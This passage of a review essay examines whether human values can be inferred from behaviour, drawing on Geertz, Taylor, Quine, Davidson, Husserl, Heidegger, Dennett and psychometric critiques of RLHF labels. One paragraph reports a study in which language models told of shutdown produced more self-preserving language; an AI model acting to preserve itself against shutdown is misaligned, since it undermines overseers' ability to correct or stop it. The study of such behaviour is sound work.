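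Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, calls each preference judgement a "miniature hermeneutic event", meaning a small act of interpretation. The annotator interprets the user's request, decides how the developer's general principles apply to it, and settles any conflict between them. The label records only which answer the annotator preferred. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) adds that an annotator's choices reflect that person's own relationship with a culture or religion and cannot represent the whole of it. A developer who infers values from the labels is therefore interpreting someone else's interpretation, as Geertz was when he wrote down Cohen's story.

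### Taylor's case against brute data

Charles Taylor gave one of the most cited arguments for interpretivism in his 1971 essay *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*. He criticised political scientists who wanted to start from "brute data", which nobody can challenge by offering a different interpretation. They hoped that if every later step was logic or statistics, nobody's intuition could affect the result. Taylor saw the same hope in the computer models of intelligence of his day, which applied fully explicit procedures to "machine-recognizable input".

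Some political acts seem easy to identify without interpretation. Sending tanks into the streets can be described physically, and the rules of a meeting make a raised hand a vote for the motion. To study motives and values, political scientists used surveys, since anyone can verify that a respondent agreed with a sentence. Critics objected that researchers had to understand people's values before they could write the questions. The researchers replied that if people who agree with a sentence are also more active in politics, that correlation is a fact no matter where the sentence came from.

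Taylor objected instead that votes exist only where people share a practice of voting. Marking and counting slips of paper is voting only if the count decides something and people can tell a real choice from a forced one. Bargaining similarly requires parties who see themselves as separate and free to walk away. Taylor cited a historian's account of the traditional Japanese village, which valued unanimous decisions so highly that two openly opposed parties would have destroyed its consensus. Villagers still discussed and adjusted their differences, but nobody could have accused a neighbour of bargaining in bad faith, because they had no practice of bargaining.

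A survey of individual opinions would miss this difference, because it isn't a difference of opinion. People can disagree about whether a negotiator was too soft only if they already share the idea of negotiating. Taylor calls such shared ideas intersubjective meanings, and he thinks they belong to the practice rather than to any individual. He compares them to the rules of chess, without which a player would just be pushing pieces of wood around a board.

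Peter Winch had made a related argument in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his view, people follow a rule only if they could get it wrong, and the practice determines what counts as a mistake or as doing the same thing again. Suppose the office worker joins the canteen queue behind a colleague who has stopped to read the noticeboard. Both are standing in line, but only the worker is queueing, so only the worker can complain when somebody pushes in.

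Winch therefore disagreed with Weber about statistics. He thought statistics might suggest that an interpretation was wrong, but that the remedy would be a better interpretation. He added that someone could know how likely every Chinese word was to occur without understanding Chinese. This example is less persuasive now that language models trained to predict words can hold a conversation in Chinese.

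Taylor accepts that once we take a practice for granted, we can treat it as a brute fact that someone voted Liberal. Similarly, nobody needs to dispute that an annotator chose response A. But a developer who says what kind of act the choice was is interpreting it. Developers who train reward models typically treat the choice as a judgement about which answer is better, but an annotator may see the job as guessing what the company wants.

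### Checking one reading against another

A developer who asks annotators how they see the job gets answers that also need interpreting. Taylor thinks this is unavoidable, because we can support a reading of someone's behaviour only with other readings. His example is shame. To recognise shame, we have to know what kind of situation is shameful and how people respond to it, for example by hiding. But hiding from shame is different from hiding from an armed pursuer, and to tell them apart we already need to understand shame. Our reading of each part depends on our reading of the whole, and vice versa, which philosophers call the hermeneutic circle.

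Sometimes, then, argument cannot settle what people mean. If someone cannot see why a remark was humiliating, we can offer more examples, but they have to interpret those too. Taylor even says that the right reply to "I don't understand" may be "change yourself". He does not conclude that interpretation is guesswork, because he thinks only an absurdly strict standard of certainty would make this ordinary human situation count as uncertainty.

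Taylor's final premise is that humans are self-interpreting animals, whose understanding of their own feelings partly makes those feelings what they are. Someone who learns from a novel to distinguish resentment from envy may come to feel the two differently. Taylor therefore rejects the view that words only label feelings that were already there. He also denies that people feel whatever they think they feel, since they can deceive themselves.

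This means that a correct interpretation can change the person it describes. Suppose a friend convinces the office worker that ordering soup every day comes more from a habit of self-denial than from thrift. The worker may accept this and order the fish, and the friend's account, though right about the earlier lunches, is then wrong about this one. This change goes deeper than when wording shifts a constructed preference, because the worker now sees the soup differently and could say why. No record of past behaviour can contain values that people will reach only through concepts they don't have yet. This is a limit in principle, though developers can keep collecting new data as people change.

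### Do the natural sciences have brute data?

Taylor's critics objected mainly to his contrast between the human and natural sciences. In 1976 the philosopher Terry Pinkard asked why the human sciences should be special if physicists have no brute data either. For example, we can read the temperature from a thermometer only if we accept a theory of how liquids expand. Richard Rorty and even Geertz also questioned the divide between the two kinds of science, according to *An extraordinary reversal*, a thesis on the dispute.

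*Returning to the Interpretive Turn* (2013), a defence of Taylor, replies that critics such as Pinkard largely neglected Taylor's claim about what human beings are. Unlike planets, people who bargain or vote have an understanding of themselves, which a researcher can get right or wrong. This is a good reply because it holds even if every thermometer reading depends on theory. But Pinkard's point is still useful. Physicists get reliable results without brute data by testing their theories and instruments against each other, so the lack of such data does not show that behaviour is poor evidence of what people value.

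Michael Martin, another critic, argues that objective interpretations seem possible despite what Taylor says. Taylor's defenders partly agree. *Returning to the Interpretive Turn* describes how Taylor later based objectivity on comparing rival accounts, and he had already argued in the 1971 essay that the better position can make sense of both itself and its opponent. Cohen's case illustrates this. If Cohen was collecting compensation, we can explain both why the tribe gave up its sheep and why soldiers who hadn't seen the talks suspected him. If he was a spy, it is hard to see why the robbers' tribe would have lined up on horseback while he picked out the best animals.

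Martin also objects that Taylor's conception of social science is too narrow, because it excludes important questions and limits researchers to concepts connected with people's own understanding of their actions. An economist can study how rents affect the birth rate without asking what a home means to anyone, and Google improved its routes without asking what driving means. Taylor lets researchers correct people's views of themselves, but that doesn't answer the complaint about scope. The objection succeeds against interpretivism as a rule for all social science, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that we can infer values without interpretation, because a value is something a person can cite as a reason, and people need concepts to do that.

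Winch's approach faces the opposite objection, that it explains too little. *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* warns that researchers who can only describe a way of life from the inside will have nothing more to say once they have described it, and no way to choose between conflicting interpretations. Taylor recommends comparing rival accounts, which at least gives researchers a way to choose.

### Does understanding only supply hypotheses?

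In 1948 the sociologist Theodore Abel argued that understanding can suggest an explanation but cannot confirm it. In one of his examples, the temperature drops sharply and a neighbour chops some wood and lights a fire. We "understand" that he was cold, because we know what we do when we feel cold. But he might have been expecting guests. To find out, we need further evidence, such as whether he also lights fires on warm days when people visit.

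Taylor replies to this kind of objection that exact prediction cannot be the test, because it is impossible in human affairs. Outside events interfere, slightly different interpretations can lead to very different forecasts, and people invent new concepts. For example, a medieval Catholic could not have predicted the Puritans in terms that would make sense of both groups, because the general idea of the sacred that historians now use to compare them came later.

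That is not enough to support Taylor's argument, because a prediction can be a good test without being exact. Forecasters who give a 70% chance of rain can check whether it rains on about 70% of such days. Abel's advice works well whenever two readings predict different behaviour, as the two annotators' readings did once the novelist was dying, but it fails when both predict the same observable behaviour in every case. The greedy and anti-greedy accounts of the worker's lunches will always predict the same orders, so no prediction can favour the account on which the worker is not trying to have a terrible lunch.

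### Quine, Davidson and charity

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine raised a similar problem about translating a completely unknown language. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit parts". Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but only after translating the speaker's word for "same", and a different translation of that word could make the answer fit the other meaning. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say and still conflict. He called this the indeterminacy of translation and held that no further fact settles which manual is right. By contrast, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves open whether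 there is a fact about a person's goals.

Donald Davidson extended Quine's problem to the whole mind. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes his interpreter as someone who has to make sense of a speaker's words and actions without any prior understanding of them. Suppose a customer at the canteen says "Suppe" and points at the curry. "Suppe" may mean curry, or the customer may think the curry is soup. The interpreter cannot work out what the word means without knowing what the customer believes, and vice versa.

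Quine and Davidson both appealed to a principle of charity. Quine used it to warn translators that if a speaker seems to say something startlingly false, the translation is probably wrong. Davidson's stronger version requires interpreters to assume that speakers are largely rational and that most of their beliefs are true.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Davidson's task as inferring a system's beliefs, desires and meanings from its behaviour alone. That is harder than inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which usually starts with information about the environment and infers only the goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that no IRL method tries to infer an agent's whole mental state from its policy.

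The closest link between the two subjects is in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), which describes IRL as an instance of "rational interpretation". In de Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we know he hates anchovies, the second explanation is more likely. De Font-Reaulx works with statistical models of how people understand each other's minds, and does not compare charity with Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. We can make that comparison by applying charity to their three accounts of the worker's lunches.

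| Account | Does charity exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Anti-greedy: the worker always picks the worst option | Yes, because the worker would be thoroughly irrational |
| Indifferent: the worker has no preferences at all | Yes, because nothing the worker wants would make sense of the orders |
| Greedy: the worker never makes a mistake | No, because no account could be more charitable |

Charity therefore excludes the same two accounts as the weak assumption that people usually serve their own goals, and like that assumption it does not help an interpreter identify when people go wrong. *Rationality and Charity* (1983) argues against strong versions of the principle for a similar reason, since psychologists and economists may have good grounds for interpreting behaviour as irrational. The philosopher Richard Grandy instead proposed a "principle of humanity", under which interpreters assume that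 other people's beliefs and desires fit together much as their own do. This allows for mistakes we can imagine making ourselves. Grandy's principle is close to how Armstrong and Mindermann think people read each other, but it works less well when interpreter and speaker have different ideas of what a sensible person would do.

A developer chooses a normative assumption, whereas Davidson thought that interpreters had no choice about charity, because a creature with mostly false beliefs and irrational desires would not have beliefs or desires at all. If he was right, we can dismiss the anti-greedy account because it fails to describe a mind. But his argument doesn't help a developer decide how to treat ordinary errors, such as how much to discount a choice that someone made when tired.

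*Figuring out what Alice wants*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes getting better assumptions by extracting the ones people already use to interpret each other. A commenter objects that these assumptions are just as unidentifiable as the preferences. We have to interpret Bob to learn how he interprets Alice. This is the hermeneutic circle again, and it makes a proof from behaviour alone impossible, but a developer can still ask Bob and compare several accounts of what he says.

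### Is alignment "thin description"?

Anthropologists have begun to apply these arguments to AI. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, says that AI systems which treat behavioural data as revealing universal values perform "thin description at civilizational scale". Her best example is Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali. The owners of two cocks bet equal sums at even odds even when one bird was visibly outmatched, and a man might stake a large part of a year's income. An observer who assumed that the owners wanted money would have to call this a blunder. Geertz argued that they were showing loyalty to their allies and protecting their standing.

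In this example, an IRL method that counted only money would make a systematic error, either treating the bets as noise or inferring a taste for losing. Neither interpretation would help it predict what the same man would do when his allies had nothing at stake. The method could do better if it included loyalty among the possible rewards, but someone would first have to know that loyalty mattered.

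Schmer-Galunder also draws on Marcel Mauss's work on gifts to argue that timing can be part of what an act means. If someone gives you a present and you immediately hand over another of equal value, you have turned a gift into a trade. A dataset that recorded only who gave what to whom would lose this distinction. Adding dates would show any delay, but an analyst might still mistake it for reluctance to reciprocate.

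Her boldest claim is that optimising for thin measures can damage the practices people care about. She compares AI to scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Germany, which planted trees in neat rows to maximise timber and eventually made the forests more vulnerable to storms and disease. The comparison illustrates how such damage could happen, but her paper is a review with no new data, so it does not establish that AI is having this effect. Milli and colleagues' Twitter experiment supports the narrower claim that optimising for engagement can promote political posts that people say they do not want.

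Schmer-Galunder acknowledges her own discipline's limits. She calls fieldwork, in which an anthropologist lives with a community for one to three years, an "impractical" alternative for AI, and notes that anthropologists long served colonial governments and imposed their own categories on the people they studied. So a thick description can be wrong too, and its detail may make the mistake more convincing. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) cites the anthropologist John Jackson's defence of thin description as a "baseline empiricism" from which research can start. For example, someone who doubts Geertz's account of the cockfights could start by checking it against a list of who bet how much on which bird.

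The criticism that descriptions are too thin applies more to a system trained on clicks than to one trained on text, because text often includes the context that clicks leave out. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) treat thickness as a matter of degree and argue that language models could partly automate thick description, which until now only human analysts could produce. If they are right, much of what Schmer-Galunder criticises is a limitation of current methods. However, *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports that the models have difficulty even labelling descriptions that anthropologists have already written.

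## What does phenomenology say that measurement leaves out?

An anthropologist's thick description explains what an action means to the people involved. Phenomenologists ask how anything comes to mean something to a person. Phenomenology is the study of how things appear in experience, and the German philosopher Edmund Husserl founded it with his *Logical Investigations* of 1900–1901. Zahavi, in *Edmund Husserl*, illustrates one of its basic ideas with Bilbao, which someone can think of as the de facto capital of the Basque Country or as the city with Frank Gehry's museum. Both thoughts are about the same place, but it appears differently in each.

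Husserl studied such differences by setting aside the question of what things really are and describing only how they appear, a step he called the *epoché*. A phenomenologist in the canteen would ignore the soup's ingredients and the sales forecast, and describe how the soup appears to someone who has come in cold and hungry.

### Husserl on Galileo

Husserl, who came to philosophy from mathematics, respected science but objected in *The Crisis of European Sciences* (1937) to what people had concluded from its success. We all start from what he called the lifeworld, the everyday world of cups to drink from and chairs to sit on, which we take for granted before any science describes it. Galileo showed how much we can learn by treating nature as mathematical, which means keeping the shapes, weights and speeds of things and leaving out whatever nobody can measure. Husserl compares this to tailoring,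 in which scientists measure the lifeworld for "a well-fitting garb of ideas" (reproduced in New Learning Online, *Husserl on the Task of Science, in and of the Lifeworld*).

Zahavi quotes Husserl's complaint that, once the world has been described mathematically, people "take for true being what is actually a method". They wrongly conclude that warmth, colour and usefulness are illusions because the equations do not contain them. *Phenomenology and Scientific Realism* (1990) describes Husserl's disagreement with Galileo as one about what counts as real. *Science and the Lebenswelt* (2022) adds that Husserl considered scientific methods the scientists' own business and did not think philosophers could improve them.

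Husserl also held that physicists study the same world the rest of us live in. A physicist calculates the temperature of the same object they pick up and put on the scale. Physicists rely on the lifeworld even in the laboratory, when they read a dial or argue about a result with colleagues. Purposes from the lifeworld also determine how precise a measurement needs to be. Zahavi gives Husserl's example of a trader selling a kilogram of oranges, who gains nothing by weighing them in micrograms.

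A developer who turns annotators' judgements into reward scores is also representing experience mathematically, and Husserl's argument gives no reason to think that the representation is inaccurate. The error would be to treat a score of 7.3 as the answer's quality itself. The InstructGPT paper avoids this error by denying that its method captures human values in general. Husserl's argument is therefore better as a warning about how people describe trained models than as an objection to training them.

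### Reading the result back into the experience

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look different because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has inverted arrowheads. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued that in our experience the lines are neither equal nor unequal, because that question arises only when we treat them as objects to measure. He therefore rejected the usual explanation, that we mistakenly see them as unequal. He used the term "objective thought" for the habit of starting from finished objects with definite properties and assuming that perception must have contained those properties all along.

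An annotator may find one answer warm and the other thorough, with neither seeming better until the form asks which is. The click produces a definite ranking, and the developer assumes that the annotator had it before clicking. Slovic's work on constructed preferences supports the view that the annotator may not have had one, but Merleau-Ponty's account conflicts with random-utility models, which give each answer an exact, if fluctuating, value for the annotator at every moment. If Merleau-Ponty is right, the experience before the click may have been rich without containing any such value, and in those cases behavioural data could not reveal one even in principle. His argument doesn't show how common those cases are, and an annotator who sees a correct sum beside a wrong one surely has a definite judgement before anyone asks.

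In *Concept and Theory Formation in the Social Sciences* (1954), Alfred Schutz, an Austrian philosopher who brought Husserl's ideas into sociology, pointed out that physicists can define an electron however they like, since electrons have no concepts of their own. The people whom social scientists study have already sorted their own activities into kinds, so social scientists build concepts about concepts, which Schutz called constructs of the second degree. For example, a recipe app may record an "abandoned session" when the user has found the recipe and started cooking.

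Schutz accepted that social scientists use models, but he asked that a model's account of an action make sense to the person who did it and to the people around them. Developers could apply this rule by showing users the labels attached to their behaviour. This would catch the error about the abandoned session. But people can accept a false account, as Wu's participants did when they defended choices they had not made, or reject a true one that embarrasses them.

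### Values that people feel

Max Scheler, one of the first philosophers to take up Husserl's phenomenology, applied it to values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler*, he thought that we see a painting's beauty much as we see its colours, without inferring it. He also thought that we grasp values through feelings, and that things attract or repel us before we have worked out what they are.

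Scheler also held that values have an objective order. From lowest to highest, they are pleasure, utility, life, culture and the holy. People may disagree about which value a thing has, as a Hindu and a rancher do about a cow, but he thought the order was the same for everyone. His evidence was that higher values last longer and fulfil us more deeply, and that people sacrifice lower values for higher ones, for example by giving up ice cream for their health.

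Sacrifices are visible in behaviour, so a record of choices can provide some evidence of how a person ranks values. But if two people refuse ice cream and only one of them likes it, the record is the same for both, even though only that one has given anything up. Scheler's claim that values have a universal order is much harder to support. A father who misses prayers to look after a sick child seems to put life above the holy, the reverse of Scheler's ranking. Scheler could reply that the father has misjudged, or that caring for the child is itself holy, but if such replies are always available, it is hard to see what would count against the theory.

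Han, Kelly and colleagues (2022) apply Scheler's theory to AI in *Aligning artificial intelligence with human values*. They conclude that designers can define a finite set of human values and adapt it to the stable tasks that AI systems will perform. They combine this with the theory of technological mediation, which holds that tools help us reach goals we already had and also shape how the world appears to us. *Living in the Flesh* gives the example of ultrasound scans, which changed people's ideas of what good parents do.

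A system might use such a list without feeling anything, just as a colour-blind driver can obey traffic lights by knowing that red is at the top. But somebody who sees red had to set that convention, and the driver will need help where the lights are mounted sideways. The theory of mediation also makes a fixed list less attractive. If ultrasound changed what people expect of parents, an AI system that advises parents may do the same, and its designers would have to keep revising the list as people used it.

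### The background that makes things relevant

Martin Heidegger, Husserl's former assistant, thought that even Husserl made experience too much like looking at objects. In *Being and Time* (1927), he described a carpenter who encounters a hammer from the start as something to drive nails with, so that the boards will hold and somebody will have a house. The carpenter does not first notice a wooden handle with a metal head and then decide what it is for. Each thing makes sense through its place in a network of purposes, which depends on what Heidegger called care. By this he meant that people's own lives are at stake for them, so things matter to them.

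The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this into an argument about computers in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). When a fire alarm sounds in a canteen, an office worker immediately looks for the exits and ignores the price of soup. A program that follows explicit rules needs a rule for which facts are relevant, then another for when that rule applies, since a fire drill is different from a fire, and so on without end. Dreyfus concluded that people don't consult such rules but rely on a background of bodily skill and common sense that nobody has ever fully stated.

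Modern language models don't rely on written rules of relevance either. For each word or word fragment, the attention mechanism calculates how much weight to give the others in the text, which the model learns to do from examples. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, accepts that attention seems to have solved the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified, and that Dreyfus was too sceptical about what engineers could achieve. But he argues that the mechanism reduces relevance to a calculation, and that nothing is relevant to the model in the way an exit is relevant to someone in a burning building.

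Heidegger's followers have in effect made two claims. The competence claim is that a machine without a lifeworld will perform badly at ordinary human tasks. The significance claim is that nothing matters to such a machine, however well it performs. If a machine without a lifeworld performed these tasks well, that would disprove the competence claim but not the significance claim.

### Can a machine without a lifeworld perform well?

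Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, make the competence claim testable. They argue that language models relate words only to other words, so the models' errors should cluster where people rely on time, mood, practical use or upbringing. They illustrate this with seven answers from GPT-4. Told that a flashlight was in the drawer and the batteries were on the shelf, GPT-4 answered that the flashlight was on the shelf. Given a sentence about a man who had forgotten his umbrella, it wrote that he reached for sunscreen because heavy rain was forecast.

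Current models do far better than those examples suggest. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that newer models are less likely to make another error they cite, explaining how Aristotle learned astronomy from Galileo, who lived many centuries later. They also grant that models can get such things right, because text carries traces of how people experience time, causes and each other. It is therefore hard to defend a strong version of the competence claim, on which machines need a lifeworld to handle ordinary common sense at all.

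The weaker claim that models will remain unreliable in these areas is harder to refute. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that the same model may answer correctly one time and wrongly the next, and they propose a test for each kind of error, such as putting historical events in order. Shakeri points to image generators that have drawn trousers with three legs, and argues that they don't understand trousers as something a two-legged body wears. But Kamb and Ganguli, whose research he cites, trace the extra leg to models that build a picture from small patches, matching each patch to its neighbours without making the whole consistent. Either a technical fault or a missing lifeworld would therefore produce the same picture. It would help to know whether models' visual errors mostly concern how people could use the objects in a picture, such as whether a chair would bear someone's weight, or just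 details such as the number of chairs.

Ackermann and Emanuilov attribute much of the progress of language models to "scaffolding" around the model, such as search tools and reinforcement learning, which in their view hides errors without removing their cause. They suggest testing models without it. This is reasonable for search tools, but reinforcement learning changes the numbers inside the network, so a model that performs better after such training is still a transformer without a lifeworld. They also say that the architecture leaves a model no option to abstain, but a model can abstain by writing that it doesn't know.

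In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued that a neural network would need human needs, emotions and something like a human body to learn human associations from its own experience. They made an exception for networks whose trainers supply the associations. Language models arguably fall under this exception, because they learn from an enormous record of associations that people with bodies have already made.

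### Could anything matter to it?

In Shakeri's version of the significance claim, people's choices have weight because they know they will die. He argues that a reinforcement learning program has nothing comparable, because it can always start another episode. He adds that the discount factor γ is there to keep an infinite sum finite and does not represent mortality.

The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that an agent survives each step. A reward t steps away is then worth γ^t of its face value, because that is the agent's chance of surviving to collect it. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of its face value. An agent that maximises discounted reward therefore behaves exactly like one that may die at any step. Shakeri can correctly reply that representing death is different from facing it, but that difference cannot be in the equations or in the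 behaviour they produce.

He also uses the absence of care to explain failures, such as a triage program that cuts costs by refusing expensive patients. He says the program has no way to recognise that it should not be optimising at all. If this is a prediction about behaviour, it fits a simple program with a fixed objective much better than a current language model, which can readily object to such a triage rule when someone describes it. If he means that the objection does not matter to the model, then the fact that the model objects is not evidence for or against his claim.

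Shakeri makes a similar complaint about RLHF, which he says trains models to speak in the average voice of anonymous raters. The comparison with averaging is only partly right, because RLHF can produce the majority's preference rather than a compromise. If 60% of annotators prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, the Bradley–Terry model scores the blunt answer about 0.4 points higher, and a language model that maximises the score will be blunt every time.

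Evidence about what matters to a model is hard to collect because models are trained on so much text about what matters to people. Ackermann and Emanuilov told twelve models that they were about to be shut down. In ten of them, self-preserving language became more common when the message followed a fictional history of reasoning. Reminding the models that they had no self or goals reduced such language in most of them. Pleas for survival therefore depend heavily on the prompt, which makes them poor evidence that a model cares about surviving. The results don't rule out that it cares, though, since people's answers also change with the wording of a question.

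Researchers could learn more by asking the narrower question of whether a model acts as if anything matters. They could check whether it notices an unmentioned danger while doing another task, whether it protects the same things when the wording changes, and whether it gives up other goals to protect them. They could also look inside the network for a representation of what is at stake, alter it and see whether the model's priorities change. Positive results would show that what is at stake shapes the model's behaviour, but they would not settle whether the model feels anything. That would also require a theory of which physical systems have experiences, so a record of outputs is in principle not enough.

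A machine may be able to infer human values even if nothing matters to it, just as a thermometer measures temperature without feeling warm. But people could build and check thermometers only because they could already tell hot from cold, and a developer similarly needs people who can tell when a model has misjudged what matters.

### Can reports of experience be ordinary data?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that scientists could study experience without a special first-person method. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he called his alternative heterophenomenology, the phenomenology of another person. The researcher records a person's speech, movements and brain activity, and interprets the speech as statements of what the person believes. The researcher then describes the world as it seems to that person, much as a reader can describe Sherlock Holmes's London without believing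 in Holmes. Dennett treated people as the authority on how things seem to them, but not on what is happening in their heads.

This neutrality would give developers evidence about annotators' experience without requiring them to trust the annotators' explanations. One of Wu's participants praised an answer they had rejected. A heterophenomenologist would record that the answer seemed specific and accurate to the participant, and leave open whether that was the reason for any choice they made.

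Dan Zahavi's *Killing the Straw Man* (2007) argues that Dennett mistook phenomenology for introspection, in which people report private mental events. Phenomenologists describe how the world appears, and others can check and correct their descriptions. They also argue that researchers need familiarity with experience to interpret reports at all. Someone who had never been in pain could record the word "stabbing" but would have little idea what it described.

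The other answer is that much of experience never becomes a belief. Heidegger's carpenter, absorbed in her work, may have no beliefs about how the hammer appears to her until an interviewer asks, and the question interrupts her absorption. Dennett replied that if people have experiences they don't believe they have, those experiences are as inaccessible to them as to anyone else. This reply is inadequate in the carpenter's case, because she might recognise a good description of her work even if she could never have produced it herself.

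The dispute matters to developers mainly because it affects how they ask questions. Dennett's method can accommodate any report, including a long interview, so it does not justify collecting only clicks. Phenomenologists add that a badly chosen question may prevent people from noticing what they experienced, and that staying neutral about their answers will not recover what they missed.

### A month with Day

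*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies from the summer of 2025 that examined how it felt to use AI as well as how well it performed. In the first, 22 people chatted for a month with Day, a human-like chatbot. Interviewers then had them mark notable moments in their own conversations and read excerpts from other people's, before showing them the profiles, memories and goals that the software had been using. Half of the participants said that Day seemed to have an agenda of its own. All of them reconsidered after seeing how it worked, but they still said things like "Day wanted depth".

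Yun and colleagues take participants' feelings of guilt and relief as evidence that something "genuinely relational" had happened. Dennett's neutrality helps correct this inference. The feelings show how Day appeared to the participants, which is what the researchers wanted to learn, but they don't show that there was a relationship.

A second study, with 20 participants, tested how well the software could infer values from chats. Participants filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values, and a language model predicted their answers on its six-point scale. The predictions were within one point of the participant's answer 63.6% of the time. Two random answers would be that close 44% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but not by a great deal.

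The interviews revealed problems that were not visible in the scores. One participant discovered that she had misread some of the questions. Another explained that she always chose something near the middle because of Korean norms about answering surveys. Her scores looked like moderate commitments, and only her explanation showed that they partly reflected those norms. A short conversation was enough to reduce this limit of current data.

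In a third study, on software engineering, five senior engineers helped choose a debugging task, ten junior engineers attempted it with an AI coding tool, and five other seniors reviewed the juniors' code and prompts. Yun and colleagues suggest reviewing prompts alongside code so that engineers keep a sense of authorship, but they leave open whether this would help people learn or just create more paperwork. They acknowledge that their methods provide depth but do not scale as surveys do.

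The hardest result to interpret is from the study of values, in which five of the 20 participants preferred the model's portrait of their values to their own questionnaire results. They may have recognised something true about themselves, or the model's explanations may have persuaded them. Some participants caught themselves deferring to the machine. Participants were not wholly uncritical, since in an earlier stage they had mostly rejected answers from a version of the chatbot with their values reversed. But nobody gave them a false chart with equally persuasive explanations, which would have shown how much of their agreement was recognition.

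## Do preference ratings and reward scores measure anything?

Yun and colleagues could not independently check whether the model or the questionnaire had described a participant's values correctly, because nobody can directly measure a person's concern for honesty. Both descriptions were numerical, like the ratings and reward scores in RLHF. Psychologists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether such numbers measure anything.

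### An apple's weight and its price

In *Statistics is not measurement*, Uher (2025) sets two criteria for measurement. Researchers must be able to justify attributing the result only to the property they set out to measure. Other people must also be able to tell from the result how much of that property there is.

Uher gives the example of buying apples. A shop's scale responds to the apples' weight, and an engineer can trace every step from their pull on the pan to the number on the display. A kilogram also means the same in every shop, because countries have agreed on its definition. The price is useful too, but it can change with supply, demand and tariffs while the apples stay the same, so it isn't a physical property of the apples. Uher calls such numbers pragmatic quantifications. She thinks they justify different conclusions from measurements, but she doesn't consider them inferior.

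In her view, psychological scores are more like prices. A score of 32 on an anxiety questionnaire has meaning only in comparison with other people's scores, not as 32 units of anything, so it may be high in one sample and ordinary in another.

Uher also accuses psychologists of the "cardinal error" of mistaking descriptions for the things they describe. Someone who ticks "agree" next to "I am often anxious" is judging a sentence. A researcher who reports the tick as a measurement of anxiety has not asked how the person understood the sentence and the answer boxes. For example, the participant who kept to the middle of Yun and colleagues' scale did so out of custom.

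*Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* (Uher, Arnulf and colleagues, 2025) describes some evidence for this criticism. Arnulf used language algorithms to analyse only the wording of questionnaire items, and got results similar to those of studies with real respondents. Some answers may therefore correlate just because the sentences mean similar things. For example, anyone who agrees with "I enjoy parties" will probably agree with "I like social gatherings". This weakens the argument that a questionnaire must measure something because its items correlate. But people still differ in how strongly they agree with both sentences, and the wording alone can't predict who will agree more.

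### Is the attribute a quantity?

Michell (2000) argues in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* that we can measure an attribute only if it is a quantity, which means that its amounts add up. For example, two one-metre planks laid end to end are as long as a two-metre plank. Whether an attribute has this structure is a question of fact, but Michell thinks psychologists have assumed the answer without testing it.

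An attribute can have an order without being a quantity. In *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, Michell considers attributes whose higher degrees differ qualitatively from the lower ones. Kindness might be like this. Most people would agree that giving a stranger a kidney is kinder than giving them directions, but there may be no answer to how many times kinder it is.

Michell divides measurement into two tasks. The scientific task is to test whether an attribute is a quantity, and the instrumental task is to build a procedure that estimates its amount. He says that psychologists went straight to the instrumental task, helped by S. S. Stevens's 1946 definition of measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to a rule. Under that definition, counting the letters in people's surnames could be a measurement of their honesty. Michell calls psychometrics,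 the field that designs psychological tests, "pathological" because it left untested its central assumption, that psychological attributes are quantities, and adopted a definition that hid the omission.

Psychologists do have a way to test the assumption. *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology* describes a theory for cases in which two attributes jointly determine an outcome:

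P = f(A + B)

P might be a person's chance of solving a puzzle, A their ability and B how easy the puzzle is, while f is any function that rises as its input rises. The test needs only the order of the results. Suppose Ann does better on puzzle 2 than Ben does on puzzle 1, and Ben does better on puzzle 3 than Cal does on puzzle 2. If ability and easiness add up, then:

Ann + puzzle 2 > Ben + puzzle 1

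Ben + puzzle 3 > Cal + puzzle 2

Adding the two lines and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves Ann + puzzle 3 > Cal + puzzle 1. Ann must therefore do better on puzzle 3 than Cal does on puzzle 1, a condition called double cancellation. If she doesn't, the two attributes do not combine by addition. According to *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, real psychological data rarely meet the theory's requirements.

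### The case for hidden attributes

Defenders of psychological measurement reply that scientists often learn about things they can't observe directly. In the early 1950s, psychologists often validated a test by correlating its scores with an independent criterion, such as later job performance. Anxiety has no obvious criterion of this kind. For such attributes, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed assessing construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the concept it is said to measure. Researchers would work out what a theory of the attribute predicts and check whether the scores match. Scores on an anxiety test, for example, should rise before an exam and should not depend much on vocabulary.

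In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a simpler standard, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This is a realist view because it requires something for the test to detect, not just a neat pattern of correlations.

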